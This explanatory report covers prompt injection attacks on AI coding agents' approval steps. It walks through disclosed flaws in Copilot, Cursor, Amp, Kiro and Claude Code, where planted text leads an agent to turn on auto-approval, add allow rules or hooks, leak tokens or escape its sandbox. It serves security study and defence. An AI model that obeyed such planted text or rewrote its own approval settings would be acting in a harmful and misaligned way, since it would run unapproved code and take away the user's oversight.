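# Prompt injection attacks that switch off or deceive the approval step in AI agents

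## What is an agent's approval step meant to prevent?

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop with tools. The tools let it read and edit files, run commands and call outside services, and the model chooses each step based on the results of the last. OWASP's *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet*, guidance from a non-profit foundation for software security, names Claude Code, Cursor and Codex among the coding agents that in 2026 install packages, run tests and push code to shared repositories on their own. Any of these actions can do damage if it is the wrong one, so many such products have an approval step, in which the agent can stop before acting and ask a person to allow or refuse the action. This step protects users against the model's mistakes and against attackers who plant text where an agent will read it, hoping the agent will follow it.

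### One tool call, from proposal to execution

Suppose a developer downloads an unfamiliar open-source project, opens it in a coding agent and types, "Set this project up so that I can run its tests." The agent sends the model this request and a list of the available tools. A language model produces only text, so it cannot open a file or start a program itself. Instead, it returns a short structured proposal that names a tool and the arguments for it. Here, it proposes using the file-reading tool to open the project's README, the introductory document that most projects include.

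The harness, which is the program around the model, checks the proposal against its rules. In this example the rules let the agent read files inside the project folder without asking, so the harness reads the README and adds its text to everything the model has seen so far. The model runs again and proposes to run an installation command that the README recommends. No rule permits that command, so the harness shows the developer an approval request, which is a message that displays the action and asks the developer to allow or refuse it. If the developer allows it, the harness runs the command and passes the output back to the model, which proposes the next step. If the developer refuses, the harness reports the refusal to the model, which has to propose something else.

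Every action goes through the harness, so it is the obvious place for a check. The README came from a stranger and shaped what the model proposed next.

### Why planted text works

Prompt injection is text in material an agent reads, such as a web page or source file, that the model follows as if its user had written it. In the example, the README might contain an instruction for coding agents to send the developer's saved passwords to an outside address as part of the installation. The attacker doesn't need access to the developer's computer and only has to write something the agent will read. OWASP lists bug reports, review comments, error messages and release notes among the places where such text can appear.

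Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types a database command into a web form and the database runs it. Developers can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the user's data to the database separately, so that the database never treats the data as a command. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, argues that language models may never have an equivalent fix. A model receives its instructions and the contents of every file it reads as one run of text, and it uses all of that text in the same way, to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word). David C calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a program with high privileges that someone with lower privileges tricks into using them. On this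 view, designers can make successful attacks rarer and less harmful, but should still plan for them.

Developers label the text in a model's input to separate the user's words from tool output, and they train models to give tool output less authority. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) examined whether models register these labels internally. They wrapped the same passages of web text in each label and trained a simple classifier to identify the label from the model's internal activity alone. Because the wording was the same under every label, the classifier could learn only the label's effect.

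The researchers then tried the classifier on a short conversation about gardening, using gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. With the correct labels in place, the classifier gave the model's own reasoning an average probability of 85% of being reasoning. That probability was 83% with every label removed and 85% with the entire conversation relabelled as the user's words. In the relabelled version, the classifier gave only a 2% probability that the reasoning came from the user. The classifier's results depended on the style of the text and hardly at all on the labels. The same kind of measurement also predicted how often attacks succeeded. Over 1,000 attempts to make agents leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where the classifier found the least confusion about the source of the text to 70% where it found the most.

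How often injection succeeds depends heavily on the model and the attacker. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on a public contest in which 464 people made over 271,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. All 13 models were vulnerable, with success rates from 0.5% for the most resistant to 8.5% for the least. The contestants could see the agent's full conversation, which an attacker who only plants text in a README could not. But an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 0.5% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 200 attempts would be 1 − 0.995²⁰⁰, or about 63%. Real attempts are not independent, so this is only a rough guide to how much protection a low success rate gives.

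In June 2026 Anthropic reported that its model Mythos 5 had achieved the best result yet on a prompt injection benchmark from the testing company Gray Swan. However, *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark that covered 19 models and 41,824 attack runs, found that greater capability does not by itself make a model robust. In the public contest, the model's family and training mattered more than its raw capability. The survey *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) finds that defences that mark untrusted text or train models to rank instructions by source reduce the risk, but that none is a general solution. Another survey, *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026), describes delimiters and role labels as useful engineering but not a hard security boundary.

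*Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (Qu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) divides an agent's work into reasoning, constructing an action, and executing it. The approval step comes between the last two. If the model proposes sending passwords to a stranger during a setup job, the developer can see that the upload isn't part of the job and refuse it, whatever led the model to propose it.

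That position also limits what the person can catch. Qu and colleagues describe a paper-reviewing agent that gives too favourable a verdict because the submission contains flattering text about itself. The agent never proposes an unauthorised action, so the user has nothing to refuse. They also describe an image-generation add-on whose hidden code copies the user's private login key to a remote server. The user may well approve running the add-on because they want an image, and the harm happens inside the tool.

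### The forms approval takes

Requesting approval for every action is the strictest arrangement and the most tiresome in a long job, so harnesses also let users approve actions in advance. An allow rule is a stored permission that lets all later actions matching a pattern run without a request. The developer in the example might allow every command that starts the project's test program. Auto-approval is a broader mode in which actions run without approval requests, which suits people who want to do something else while the agent works.

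Workspace trust comes earlier than any of these. When opening a project folder, the user states once that they trust its contents. That trust can cover settings files that come with the project, some of which affect what the agent may do or which programs start alongside it. The user may therefore have made a large decision before the agent has read any project files or proposed a particular action to judge.

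Another kind of approval concerns where tools come from. Many agents connect to outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard. A program that offers tools in this way is a tool server. A server for a company's bug tracker, for example, might offer one tool that searches bug reports and another that adds a comment. For each tool, the server supplies a tool description, which is text explaining what the tool does and when to use it. The harness passes that text to the model, so an attacker can put an injection there, and OWASP advises users to check descriptions for hidden instructions. A harness may ask the user to approve a server only once, on first connection, and then leave it connected. OWASP warns that a server can change its tool definitions after that approval.

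All these standing answers have to be stored somewhere. Often that is a settings file on the same computer where the agent edits files.

### Why so much rests on a yes or no

OWASP's 2025 list of the main security risks in applications built on language models recommends human approval under two headings. *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection* calls for it before high-risk actions, and *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* calls for it before high-impact ones. Excessive agency is OWASP's term for the weakness that lets a system do damage when its model produces unexpected or manipulated output, whether the cause is an attack, a mistake by the model or something else. Google's *Mitigate prompt injection attacks*, part of its guidance for Android developers, likewise calls for explicit human approval before an app changes settings, makes a purchase or sends a message at a model's suggestion.

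OWASP traces excessive agency to too much functionality, too many permissions and too much autonomy. Its example is an assistant that summarises a user's email. A malicious message tricks the model into searching the inbox for sensitive information and forwarding it to the attacker. The developer could have prevented this by choosing a mail tool that cannot send messages, or by giving the assistant read-only access to the mail service. Without either safeguard, the user could still review each outgoing message and press "send" themselves. In a well-built email assistant, approval is one of several protections, so the attack fails even if the user is careless.

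A coding agent is harder to confine in this way. OWASP advises developers to avoid open-ended tools where possible, such as one that runs any shell command, but a coding agent can hardly do its job without one. Its permissions could still be narrower, and OWASP recommends running agents in a sandbox, an enclosed environment that limits which files and network addresses a program can reach. Without a sandbox, OWASP notes, a compromised agent has the same privileges as the developer, so it can read the developer's keys and change the developer's code. Two of the three protections in the email example are then largely missing, and stopping an attack depends mostly on the approval request. OWASP adds that many developers run their agents with automatic acceptance switched on, which removes that protection too.

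Specialists have grown more concerned about this. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) reported that prompt injection kept first place in the 2026 edition of OWASP's list, while excessive agency rose from sixth to third. The ranking reflects practitioners' judgement more than recorded incidents, which alone would not have put prompt injection in the top ten. OWASP's explanation is that security teams work hard to prevent it, so few clean cases reach a public database. That may be right, but the count would also be low if attackers had so far found easier methods.

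The public record is fuller on flaws that researchers found and reported. A publicly known software vulnerability usually receives a CVE, an identifier that lets everyone refer to the same flaw. For example, CVE-2026-39313 is a flaw in the program mcp-framework before version 0.2.22 that let anyone who could reach the server exhaust its memory without logging in. An entry usually comes with a severity score from 0 to 10 under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), where scores from 7.0 count as high and scores from 9.0 as critical. The basic score reflects how easily an attacker could use the flaw, including whether a victim has to do something first, and how much harm would follow. It does not measure how many people have been attacked, so a flaw that no one has exploited can still score 9.

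### Three conditions

An approval step can protect the developer only if the request appears, it describes the action truthfully, and the action that runs is the one the developer approved. In the setup job from earlier, any of these conditions can fail.

An attack can stop the approval request from appearing. Instructions planted in the README can make the agent change a settings file in the project folder so that auto-approval is turned on. If the harness lets the agent edit project files without asking, the developer gets no request for this edit or for any later action, and the installation appears to go smoothly. GitHub Copilot, a widely used coding assistant, had a flaw of this kind.

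Now suppose the harness does ask for approval, but puts a summary written by the model at the top of the request. The planted text leads the model to describe a command as installing the project's dependencies, when the command also uploads a file of passwords. The developer finds the summary reasonable and clicks "allow", without knowing that the command includes the upload.

Even when an approval request is truthful, the action can change after the developer approves it. For example, an agent asks to run the project's setup script, and the developer reads the script, finds it harmless and agrees. Just before the harness runs the script, a program left running by an earlier installation step rewrites the file, so the harness runs the new version. This approval step lacks approval binding, the property that the action executed is exactly the action approved. A tool server causes the same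 failure if it alters a tool after the user has accepted it, though the altered action may run weeks after the approval.

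## How could injected text switch off GitHub Copilot's approval requests?

In Visual Studio Code, Microsoft's code editor, GitHub Copilot has an agent mode that can edit a project's files and run commands. In the summer of 2025, agent mode asked the user before running most commands but not before editing a file in the project folder. A single line in one of those files could turn off every approval request. An attacker could therefore plant text in a source file or web page that led the agent to add that line and then run a command the attacker had chosen. Microsoft published the flaw on 12 August 2025 as CVE-2025-53773.

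### Two design choices

VS Code keeps its options in text files called `settings.json`. Each user has one for all their work, and a project can have its own in a folder named `.vscode`. A project's file could include the option `chat.tools.autoApprove`. Setting it to `true` stopped Copilot from asking for confirmation of anything, including terminal commands and web requests. Users call this "YOLO mode". Microsoft labelled the option experimental but included it in the standard VS Code download.

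The other design choice was that agent mode wrote its edits straight to disk and only then showed them to the user, with buttons to keep or undo them. This only looked like an approval step. GitHub's *Safeguarding VS Code against prompt injections* explains that the "keep" button did nothing, because the file had already changed. Microsoft designed it this way so that the agent could work through several files step by step. The order rarely matters for ordinary source code, which usually does nothing until someone runs it. But VS Code reloads its settings whenever they change, so an edit to `settings.json` took effect before the user could click "undo".

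Planted text could turn off the requests and run a command only because Copilot edited project files without asking and Microsoft kept the auto-approval setting in the project folder. If the setting had been somewhere Copilot could not write, the planted text could still have damaged the source code, but a dangerous terminal command would have produced an approval request. If Copilot had asked before every edit, the developer would have seen a request to change an approval setting in the middle of, say, a code review, and could have refused it.

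The one exception is an attacker who supplied the whole project and could presumably have put the line in its settings file beforehand. Workspace trust would then have been the main obstacle. Together, the two choices made the attack available to people with much less access, who only needed to get the agent to read some text.

### The demonstrations

Three researchers found the flaw independently. One was Johann Rehberger, who described his work in *GitHub Copilot*, a post on his blog Embrace The Red. He first noticed the unapproved edits, then looked for a project setting that would make them dangerous. In his demonstration, the developer asked Copilot about a source file that contained the planted instructions. Copilot added the setting, which turned on auto-approval immediately, and then ran a command that opened the computer's calculator. Security researchers often open the calculator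 as harmless proof that they could have started any program. Rehberger reported that the setting worked on Windows, macOS and Linux, and he published recordings of the attack on the first two. He also got Copilot to download malware that connected the computer to a server under his control.

A developer who read the source file could have spotted the instructions, so Rehberger tried a version written in invisible characters. It worked several times, but he called such attacks "very unreliable", because models often refuse the text and VS Code usually displays a warning about the characters. Rehberger pointed out that the text could also come from a web page or a tool server's reply, and a developer is less likely to read either closely.

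Markus Vervier of the security company Persistent Security hid instructions in a project's README. In the company's write-up, *Part III*, the developer only has to ask Copilot to review the code, and Copilot reads the README as part of the review. The attack worked with GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini and other models, so switching between them would not have protected the user. A simplified example in the write-up gives the setting a different name, but Rehberger and GitHub both identify it as `chat.tools.autoApprove`. Persistent Security also reported the problem to GitLab, which fixed its own assistant before opening its agent platform to the public.

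Vervier and Rehberger both warned that the planted text could act as a worm by making the agent copy it into other projects, where it would reach other developers' agents. Persistent Security recorded one step of this, in which the text spread from a project's embedded subproject into the main project. Neither researcher reported spread from one developer's computer to another's.

The third finder, Ari Marzouk, published a larger collection of flaws in coding tools in December 2025. The Hacker News (2025) reported on that research and listed CVE-2025-53773 among the cases in which planted text makes an agent edit the editor's settings so that the editor starts a malicious program. The competing tools Cursor, Roo Code and Zed.dev had flaws of the same kind. Marzouk's attack doesn't use the auto-approval setting, so it would still have worked if Microsoft had stopped Rehberger's by ignoring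 that setting in project files. Allowing edits without approval was therefore the more serious of the two design choices. Rehberger had reached a similar view when Microsoft asked him for more information, and he told the company that the agent could also write to other files in the project folder that could lead to code execution.

### Microsoft's response and severity score

Rehberger reported the flaw on 29 June 2025. Microsoft reproduced it and told him a few weeks later that it was already tracking the issue. It released a patch in its monthly security update on 12 August.

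Microsoft's advisory, *MSRC_CVE-2025-53773* (2025), gives the flaw a CVSS score of 7.8 and rates it "Important" on the company's own scale. The attack is easy to carry out and requires no account or privileges on the victim's computer. If it succeeds, the attacker can read the victim's data, change it or make the computer unusable.

The score stayed below 9 for two reasons. The victim has to do something to set off the attack, such as asking Copilot about an infected file, and the attack was classed as "local" because the harmful command runs on the victim's own computer. Microsoft still called the flaw "remote code execution", explaining that "remote" describes where the attacker is.

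The local rating lowers the score considerably. CVSS adds a score for impact, here about 5.9, to one for how easily an attacker can exploit the flaw, here about 1.8, and rounds the total up. If Microsoft had classed this as a network attack and changed nothing else, the second figure would have been about 2.8 and the total 8.8. Microsoft chose the network rating for CVE-2025-64660, a related Copilot flaw that it published in November 2025. According to STAR Labs' *GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio Code* (2025), that flaw scored 8.0, even though the attacker needed some privileges to use it. Much of the gap between the two scores comes from how Microsoft classified the attacker's position, which a developer could easily mistake for a sign that the August flaw was milder.

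Microsoft knew of no attacks when it published the advisory and considered exploitation "less likely". The US cybersecurity agency CISA also recorded no exploitation, but it made that assessment within a day of publication. GCVE's database entry, *GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2025), reproduces CISA's assessment and includes a statistical forecast from June 2026. The forecast gives about a 12% chance of exploitation in the following 30 days, higher than for roughly 94% of the flaws it covers, but it isn't evidence that anyone had used the flaw against a real developer.

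### GitHub's tests of Copilot Chat

GitHub had also been investigating this weakness. On 25 August 2025 its researcher Michael Stepankin published an account of his security review of Copilot Chat, the VS Code extension that contains agent mode. He had tested the unapproved edits in late May, a month before Rehberger's report, which may be why Microsoft already knew of the problem.

Stepankin wanted to see whether he could make Copilot do something harmful without the user's confirmation. Each built-in tool in VS Code can show a confirmation message before it runs. Tools from outside servers always required confirmation, but some standard tools, such as the one that reads files, ran without it. Stepankin looked for tools that needed no confirmation but could do damage.

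He put his instructions in a GitHub issue, which is a public bug report or discussion, and then asked Copilot what the issue was about. His first target was a GitHub token, a stored credential that lets software act on GitHub in the user's name. Copilot could read the file containing the token without approval. To send the token out, it needed the web-fetching tool, which asked for confirmation unless the address was on a list of trusted sites. The tool compared the address with the list as text, without working out which site it led to, so an attacker's site could pass as a trusted one. GPT-4o followed the planted instructions instead of summarising the issue, and the token left the computer without a request for the user's approval.

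VS Code's developers then stopped the fetching tool from using the trusted list, which they had created for a different purpose, and required confirmation for every new address. Stepankin later found that a second tool, a small browser for testing websites on the developer's own computer, also opened outside sites without confirmation and leaked the token in the same way. That tool now requires confirmation before opening a new address too.

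In his third test, Copilot used its file-editing tool to change a settings file outside the project so that VS Code would start a different program in place of one of the user's tool servers. VS Code reloaded the file immediately, and the calculator opened before Stepankin could review the edit. He considered this attack easier to notice than the two token leaks because the changed lines appear on the screen. But by then the program is already running, so the user can only limit the damage.

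GitHub did not expect better models to solve the problem soon. VS Code sends the user's words and the tool output to Copilot's servers in separate, labelled fields, but the servers then combine them into one text for the model. Ye and colleagues later measured the consequences. Models often did not follow Stepankin's instructions at first, so he had to find wording that worked. He eventually misled GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. Claude Sonnet 4 seemed the most resistant, but he could still trick it reliably. Copilot also ran its models at a temperature of 0, a setting that makes them give much the same answer to the same input each time. This helps with coding, but it also means an attack that has worked once will probably work again.

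### Which products did Microsoft fix, and when?

In the CVE record, Microsoft lists only one affected product, Visual Studio 2022 version 17.14, and gives 17.14.12 as the fixed release. Visual Studio is a separate program from VS Code. According to Microsoft's *Visual Studio release notes*, Copilot's agent mode left preview there in version 17.14, which is probably why the record starts with that version. The advisory tells users to install the update but does not explain what it changed.

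The record does not mention VS Code, where Rehberger and Vervier had both demonstrated the attack. Rehberger wrote that the August security release had fixed the flaw, but the published documents point to a later fix for VS Code. Microsoft's notes for the 7 August version, *July 2025 (version 1.103)* (2025), describe a new dialog that asks the user to trust a tool server when its configuration has changed, but they don't mention the auto-approval setting or edits to settings files.

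Nearly two weeks after the patch, GitHub wrote that VS Code no longer let the agent edit files outside the project. This restriction would have stopped Stepankin's third attack but not Rehberger's, because the settings file Rehberger used was inside the project. GitHub also wrote that VS Code would soon ask users to confirm edits to configuration files, and that only Insiders, its test edition, did so at the time. The feature reached the ordinary edition on 11 September, in version 1.104.

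Microsoft may have made an unannounced change to VS Code in August, which would reconcile these documents with Rehberger's statement. If it did not, ordinary users remained exposed for about a month after he published the details. Version 1.104 is the first ordinary release with a documented protection against his attack.

That protection has two parts, which Microsoft's *August 2025 (version 1.104)* (2025) describes separately. The agent now has to ask before it edits certain files. By default, these are files outside the project, files in common system folders, and "dotfiles", which are configuration files whose name or folder name starts with a dot, such as those in `.vscode`. An instruction to change the project's settings should therefore produce an approval request.

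Microsoft also renamed the auto-approval setting to `chat.tools.global.autoApprove` and did not carry over old choices, so the old line stopped working whether a user or an attacker had added it. VS Code now shows a warning the first time the new setting would take effect, so a user may be able to back out even if an attacker changes the file. Microsoft gave a different reason for these changes, saying it had seen people switch the setting on without thinking about the consequences, some because they mistakenly believed they needed it to auto-approve terminal commands. Anyone checking a computer for the setting should look for both names, in the project's `.vscode/settings.json` and in the user's own settings.

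### Did the fix hold?

The new confirmation blocked the attack that Rehberger had shown, but blocking similar attacks depended on a complete list of sensitive files and a check that covered every edit. CVE-2025-64660, the flaw from November, involved a different kind of configuration file, which describes a multi-folder workspace and can override its settings. ahacker1 later reported in *RCE in VS Code Copilot Chat* that the confirmation did not cover every kind of file edit.

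The setting still exists in late 2026. Microsoft's *Manage approvals and permissions* warns that it removes confirmation in every workspace and recommends auto-approval for a single session instead. GitHub lets organisations disable the setting so that their staff cannot turn it back on. Microsoft has also reduced what a project's own files can do. The newer Copilot harness takes saved approvals for terminal commands and web addresses from the user's settings, and VS Code does not copy in any from the project's settings. An older harness, which Microsoft plans to remove in February 2027, still supports some approvals stored with the project.

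Microsoft's current advice to developers, *Secure development with AI in VS Code*, describes the confirmation for sensitive files as a limited protection. The confirmation applies only to editing tools that support it, so a terminal command that the user has already allowed may change a sensitive file without triggering it. Auto-approval modes can also bypass it. As in 2025, an edit may be saved to disk before the user reviews it.

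## Which other configuration files let an agent get around approval?

Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, had a related flaw in the summer of 2025. An attacker could plant text that led the agent to change Cursor's list of tool servers. Cursor then started the program listed in the new entry without asking the user. Researchers at Aim Labs, part of Aim Security, called the flaw CurXecute (CVE-2025-54135).

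### A program that starts without a request

Many tool servers run on the user's own computer, and the editor has to start them. Cursor reads each server's name and the command that starts it from a file named `mcp.json`, either in the project's `.cursor` folder or in a similar folder among the user's own files. The command doesn't have to start a real tool server, so anyone who can write to this file can run a program of their choice.

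According to MITRE's *Cursor Agent is vulnerable to prompt injection via MCP Special Files* (2025), the official CVE record, Cursor's agent could write to most project files freely and needed approval to edit a dotfile, but not to create one. If a project had no tool-server file yet, the agent could therefore create it without approval.

Abu (2025) describes Aim Labs' demonstration in *When Public Prompts Turn Into Local Shells*. A developer had connected Cursor to Slack, a workplace chat service, and an attacker posted a message in a public channel. When the developer asked for a summary of their messages, the agent read the planted text and suggested an edit to the tool-server list. Like Copilot, Cursor saved the edit to disk before the developer had reviewed it. It also started the new entry immediately, so rejecting the edit could not prevent the attacker's program from running. The test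 program only created an empty file to prove that it had run.

Abu describes the list in the user's files and attributes the problem to the early saving, while the CVE record describes the project's list and attributes the problem to the missing check on new files. These are probably two ways to get the same result, since each depends on a different mistake.

Unlike the Copilot attack, this one left approval requests on. Cursor would still have asked the user to approve terminal commands, the user could have refused them, and the approval settings would have looked unchanged. The attacker's program never appeared in a request because the agent didn't run it. The agent only wrote a file, and Cursor started the program as part of its normal handling of tool servers. The attacker also needed less from the agent than in the Copilot attack, since a single edit was enough.

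Published severity scores for the flaw range from 8.5 to 9.8. GitHub, which issued the CVE from Cursor's advisory, scored it 8.6, although its ratings produce 8.5 under the standard formula. *Frequently Asked Questions About Vulnerabilities in Cursor IDE*, from the security company Tenable, also gives 8.5. The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), whose ratings appear in cve.yack.one's *CVE-2025-54135*, scored it 9.8. GitHub considered the attack difficult and assumed that the attacker needed some privileges, while NVD considered it easy and assumed none.

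According to both assessments, the victim doesn't have to do anything, although in Abu's example the victim asks for a summary. Microsoft counted asking Copilot a similar question as user interaction, so the scores don't reliably show which of the two flaws was worse.

Aim Labs reported the problem on 7 July 2025, and Cursor merged a fix the next day. Abu names version 1.3 as the fixed release. Cursor released that version on 29 July, according to The Hacker News (2025). The CVE record lists every version before 1.3.9 as affected. AhnLab's *Cursor Security Update Advisory (CVE-2025-54135)* also gives 1.3.9 as the fix but lists only 1.2.1 and earlier as affected, without explaining the status of the versions in between. The cautious choice was therefore 1.3.9 or later. Tenable reported no exploitation before the disclosure.

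Cursor's protection of the file later failed in another way. Geordie AI's *Technical Advisory* covers five Cursor flaws from October 2025, including CVE-2025-59944, in which the check on the tool-server file treated capital and lowercase letters as different. Many computers ignore that difference in file names, so the agent could still reach the file under a different capitalization. *CVE-2025-61590*, from Spain's national cybersecurity institute (INCIBE), describes another flaw involving the editor's workspace file, the same kind of file that caused a problem for Copilot in November.

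### Allow rules that the agent could write

Amp, a coding agent from Sourcegraph, kept its settings in the user's VS Code settings file, which is outside the project folder, but Amp could write outside that folder without approval. Rehberger, who had found the Copilot flaw, considers this file generally a good place for settings because most agents can write only inside the project folder.

In Embrace The Red's *Amp Code*, Rehberger describes two ways to exploit this. The agent could add to the list of commands it was allowed to run without asking, or it could add a tool server, which Amp started immediately, as Cursor did. He demonstrated the second by putting the instructions in a comment at the top of a source file. Sourcegraph fixed the flaw within a few days of his report in July 2025.

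A new allow rule can be harder to notice than a setting that turns off all approval requests, because if the rule covers a single program, the user still gets requests for everything else. A rule that matches every command has the same effect as turning off all requests.

Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, stored its allow rules in the project's VS Code settings file. Embrace The Red's *AWS Kiro* explains that the agent could edit this file without the developer's consent and so approve its own commands. Amazon had fixed the flaw by 5 August 2025, in version 0.1.42. Embrace The Red notes that the flaw received no CVE, so a count based only on CVE records would miss it. Intezer (2026), a security company, reported in July 2026 that text on a web page could make Kiro start an attacker's program through the list of tool servers in the user's own files.

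Cursor's command-line agent had a similar weakness in its permissions file, which the developers had tried to protect. According to INCIBE's *CVE-2025-61593* (2025), planted text could still get the agent to change the file on computers that treat capital and lowercase letters in file names as the same. As in Amp, a separate settings file helped only if the harness reliably stopped the agent from writing to it.

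### Hooks

A hook is a command that the harness runs automatically at a fixed point, such as the start of a session, just before a tool call or the end of a turn. Cursor's *Hooks* suggests using them to format code after each edit, scan for secrets and control risky database operations. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, has a similar feature. The model doesn't decide whether hooks run, so a team that wants every edited file checked doesn't have to rely on the model to do it.

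The harness normally runs hooks without an approval request, so adding a hook is another way to start a program without approval, much like adding an entry to the tool-server list. Hooks can also strengthen the approval step, because a hook that runs before a tool call can block the call.

Git, the program most developers use to record changes to their code, also runs hooks at certain moments. CVELogic's *Cursor sandbox escape via Git hooks* (2026) describes a flaw in Cursor before version 2.5 that let an injected agent write to Git's settings and hooks. Git would then run the new commands outside Cursor's sandbox the next time something triggered them.

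### Project settings that took effect before consent

Claude Code reads some of its settings from files in the project, so that everyone on a team can share them. *Caught in the Hook* (Donenfeld and Vanunu, 2026), a February report from the security company Check Point, describes three flaws that an attacker could exploit through these files. Anthropic had fixed all three before the report came out. In each case, the victim downloads a project the attacker has prepared and starts Claude Code in it, and the attacker doesn't need to mislead the model.

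One of the flaws involved hooks. When a user started Claude Code in a new folder, a dialog asked whether they trusted the folder and mentioned that Claude Code might execute files "with your permission". When Donenfeld and Vanunu accepted, a hook in the project's settings immediately opened the calculator. They had expected another request because Claude Code normally asked before running a command, and the dialog's wording gave users good reason to expect one too. Anthropic introduced a clearer warning in August 2025 and published an advisory, but this flaw has no CVE of its own.

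The new dialog also warned about tool servers that came with the project. The researchers then found two project settings that approved these servers in advance. Anthropic had provided the settings so that colleagues could share tools without each setting them up. With one of them in place, Claude Code started the server, and the calculator opened, before the user had answered the dialog. MITRE's *CVE-2025-59536* attributes this to a bug in the startup trust dialog in versions before 1.0.111. Since the fix in September 2025, servers wait for the user's approval even if the project's settings already approve them.

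The remaining flaw, CVE-2026-21852, exposed the user's API key instead of starting a program. A project could change the address to which Claude Code sent its requests to the model. Claude Code sent the key, a credential for the user's Anthropic account, to that address before the user had answered the trust dialog. An attacker with the key could run up charges and, in some cases, reach files that the user's team had stored with Anthropic. Anthropic fixed this in December 2025 by holding back all network requests until the user accepts the dialog.

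*Critical Vulnerabilities in Claude Code Could Enable Remote Code Execution*, from Thailand's national cybersecurity response team (ThaiCERT), lists severity scores of 8.7 for both the hooks flaw and CVE-2025-59536, and 5.3 for the flaw that exposes the key.

Claude Code had a gap similar to Cursor's missing check on new files. Its Linux sandbox was supposed to stop programs inside it from changing Claude Code's settings. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-25725*, the sandbox didn't protect the project's main settings file if the file didn't exist when Claude Code started. Malicious code in the sandbox could create the file and add a hook, which would run outside the sandbox the next time the user started Claude Code. Anthropic fixed this in version 2.1.2.

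In *TrustFall*, the security company Adversa AI traces three Claude Code patches in six months to project-level settings and criticises Anthropic for fixing each problem separately. Adversa AI also found in 2026 that four command-line agents, from Anthropic, Google, Cursor and GitHub, could start a project's tool servers as soon as the user trusted the folder.

### One agent's settings, another agent's hooks

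Cursor can run hooks written for Claude Code. Before version 3.0.0, it ran hook commands from one of Claude Code's settings files in the project without asking the user to approve them. Cursor's agent could write to that file, so it could add commands that would run without approval. NVD's *CVE-2026-48124* records the flaw.

Eilon Cohen of Pillar Security found that an agent could use a hook to escape Cursor's sandbox. Cohen (2026), in *The hook was already in the workspace*, describes asking the agent to write a small script inside the project and register it as a hook to run at the end of the turn. When the agent finished, Cursor ran the script outside the sandbox and the calculator opened. Cohen gave the agent these instructions directly but points out that an attacker could hide them in a README. The test showed that the escape works, but it didn't measure how often planted text would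 get a model to try this.

Cohen thinks developers easily overlook files that their product reads only for compatibility with another product. They protect their own product's main settings folder but treat the other product's folder as ordinary project content, even though the harness will run a command from either one.

The problem grows with each agent a developer uses in the same folder. Suppose two agents each ask before changing their own settings but treat the other's settings as ordinary files. Planted text that reaches one agent can then make it change what the other may do. With *n* agents there are *n*(*n* − 1) writer-target pairs, or 12 for four agents. To prevent this, each harness would have to recognise the settings files of every other agent in the folder, including agents released after it. Cohen's test needed only one agent, because Cursor both wrote the file and ran the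 hook.

Cursor's *Third Party Hooks* lists seven sources from which Cursor can load hooks, three of them belonging to Claude Code. Cursor runs the matching hooks from all seven, and if two give conflicting answers, it follows the one from the higher-ranked source. An attacker who only wants to start a program can therefore use even the lowest-ranked source.

Cursor now imports these hooks by default, but in May 2026 it still told users to turn the feature on themselves. Cohen doesn't mention whether the attack worked only if users had done so, so it is hard to estimate how many the flaw affected.

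INCIBE's *CVE-2026-48124* (2026) rates the flaw 8.5 under CVSS 4.0. This isn't directly comparable with CurXecute's 8.6, because that score uses CVSS 3.1.

Pillar Security found similar weaknesses in Cursor, OpenAI's Codex, and Google's Gemini CLI and Antigravity (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, 2026, *The Week of Sandbox Escapes*). In almost every case, the agent only had to write something that a trusted program outside the sandbox would later use. Google downgraded both findings about its own products, according to The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them*.

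### Who wrote the file?

An attack through a configuration file is prompt injection only if planted text leads the agent to write the file. If the file comes with a hostile project, the attacker wrote it directly and the harness applies it. The table sorts the main cases by who wrote the file and what it controls.

| Case | What the file controls | Who writes it | Prompt injection? |
|---|---|---|---|
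| GitHub Copilot, CVE-2025-53773 | Whether the harness asks | Injected agent | Yes |
| Amp and Kiro, allow rules | Which commands count as allowed | Injected agent | Yes |
| Cursor, CVE-2025-54135 | Which programs start automatically | Injected agent | Yes |
| Amp, tool server | Which programs start automatically | Injected agent | Yes |
| Claude Code, hooks flaw | Which programs start automatically | Author of the project | No |
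| Claude Code, CVE-2025-59536 | Which tool servers count as approved and how they start | Author of the project | No |
| Cursor, CVE-2026-48124 | Which programs start automatically | Injected agent or author of the project | Only if the agent writes it |

A model that resisted every planted instruction would have prevented the attacks on Copilot, Amp and Kiro, and the one on Cursor's tool-server list, but not Check Point's attacks on Claude Code. The main protection against those was the trust dialog, which lets a cautious user reject a stranger's project. That dialog does little against injection, because a developer can rightly trust their employer's code and still ask the agent to read a message from an attacker.

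Settings that come with a project need a different fix from settings the agent changes. Requiring approval before the agent edits a settings file doesn't help if the dangerous line came with the project. Ignoring project settings until the user trusts the folder blocks that line at first, but the agent can change the settings later, and outsiders can add new files after the user has trusted the project. Kupchik (2026), in *No PR is Safe from Captain Hooks*, reported that hooks in an outsider's proposed change could run on a maintainer's computer during a Cursor review. The disclosure programme classed the report as out of scope.

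Both kinds of attacker could exploit CVE-2026-48124, so neither protection would have been enough. Cohen recommends asking the user before a project's hook runs, whoever wrote the file, and showing the command and the name of the file it came from. Cohen's stronger recommendation is to run hooks in the same sandbox as the agent's own commands, which would limit the damage even if the user approved a malicious one.

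## What happens when a tool changes after the user has approved it?

After a user approves a tool server, someone can still change the command that starts it, the tool descriptions the model reads, or what the server does when the agent calls it. A check on one can miss a change to the others.

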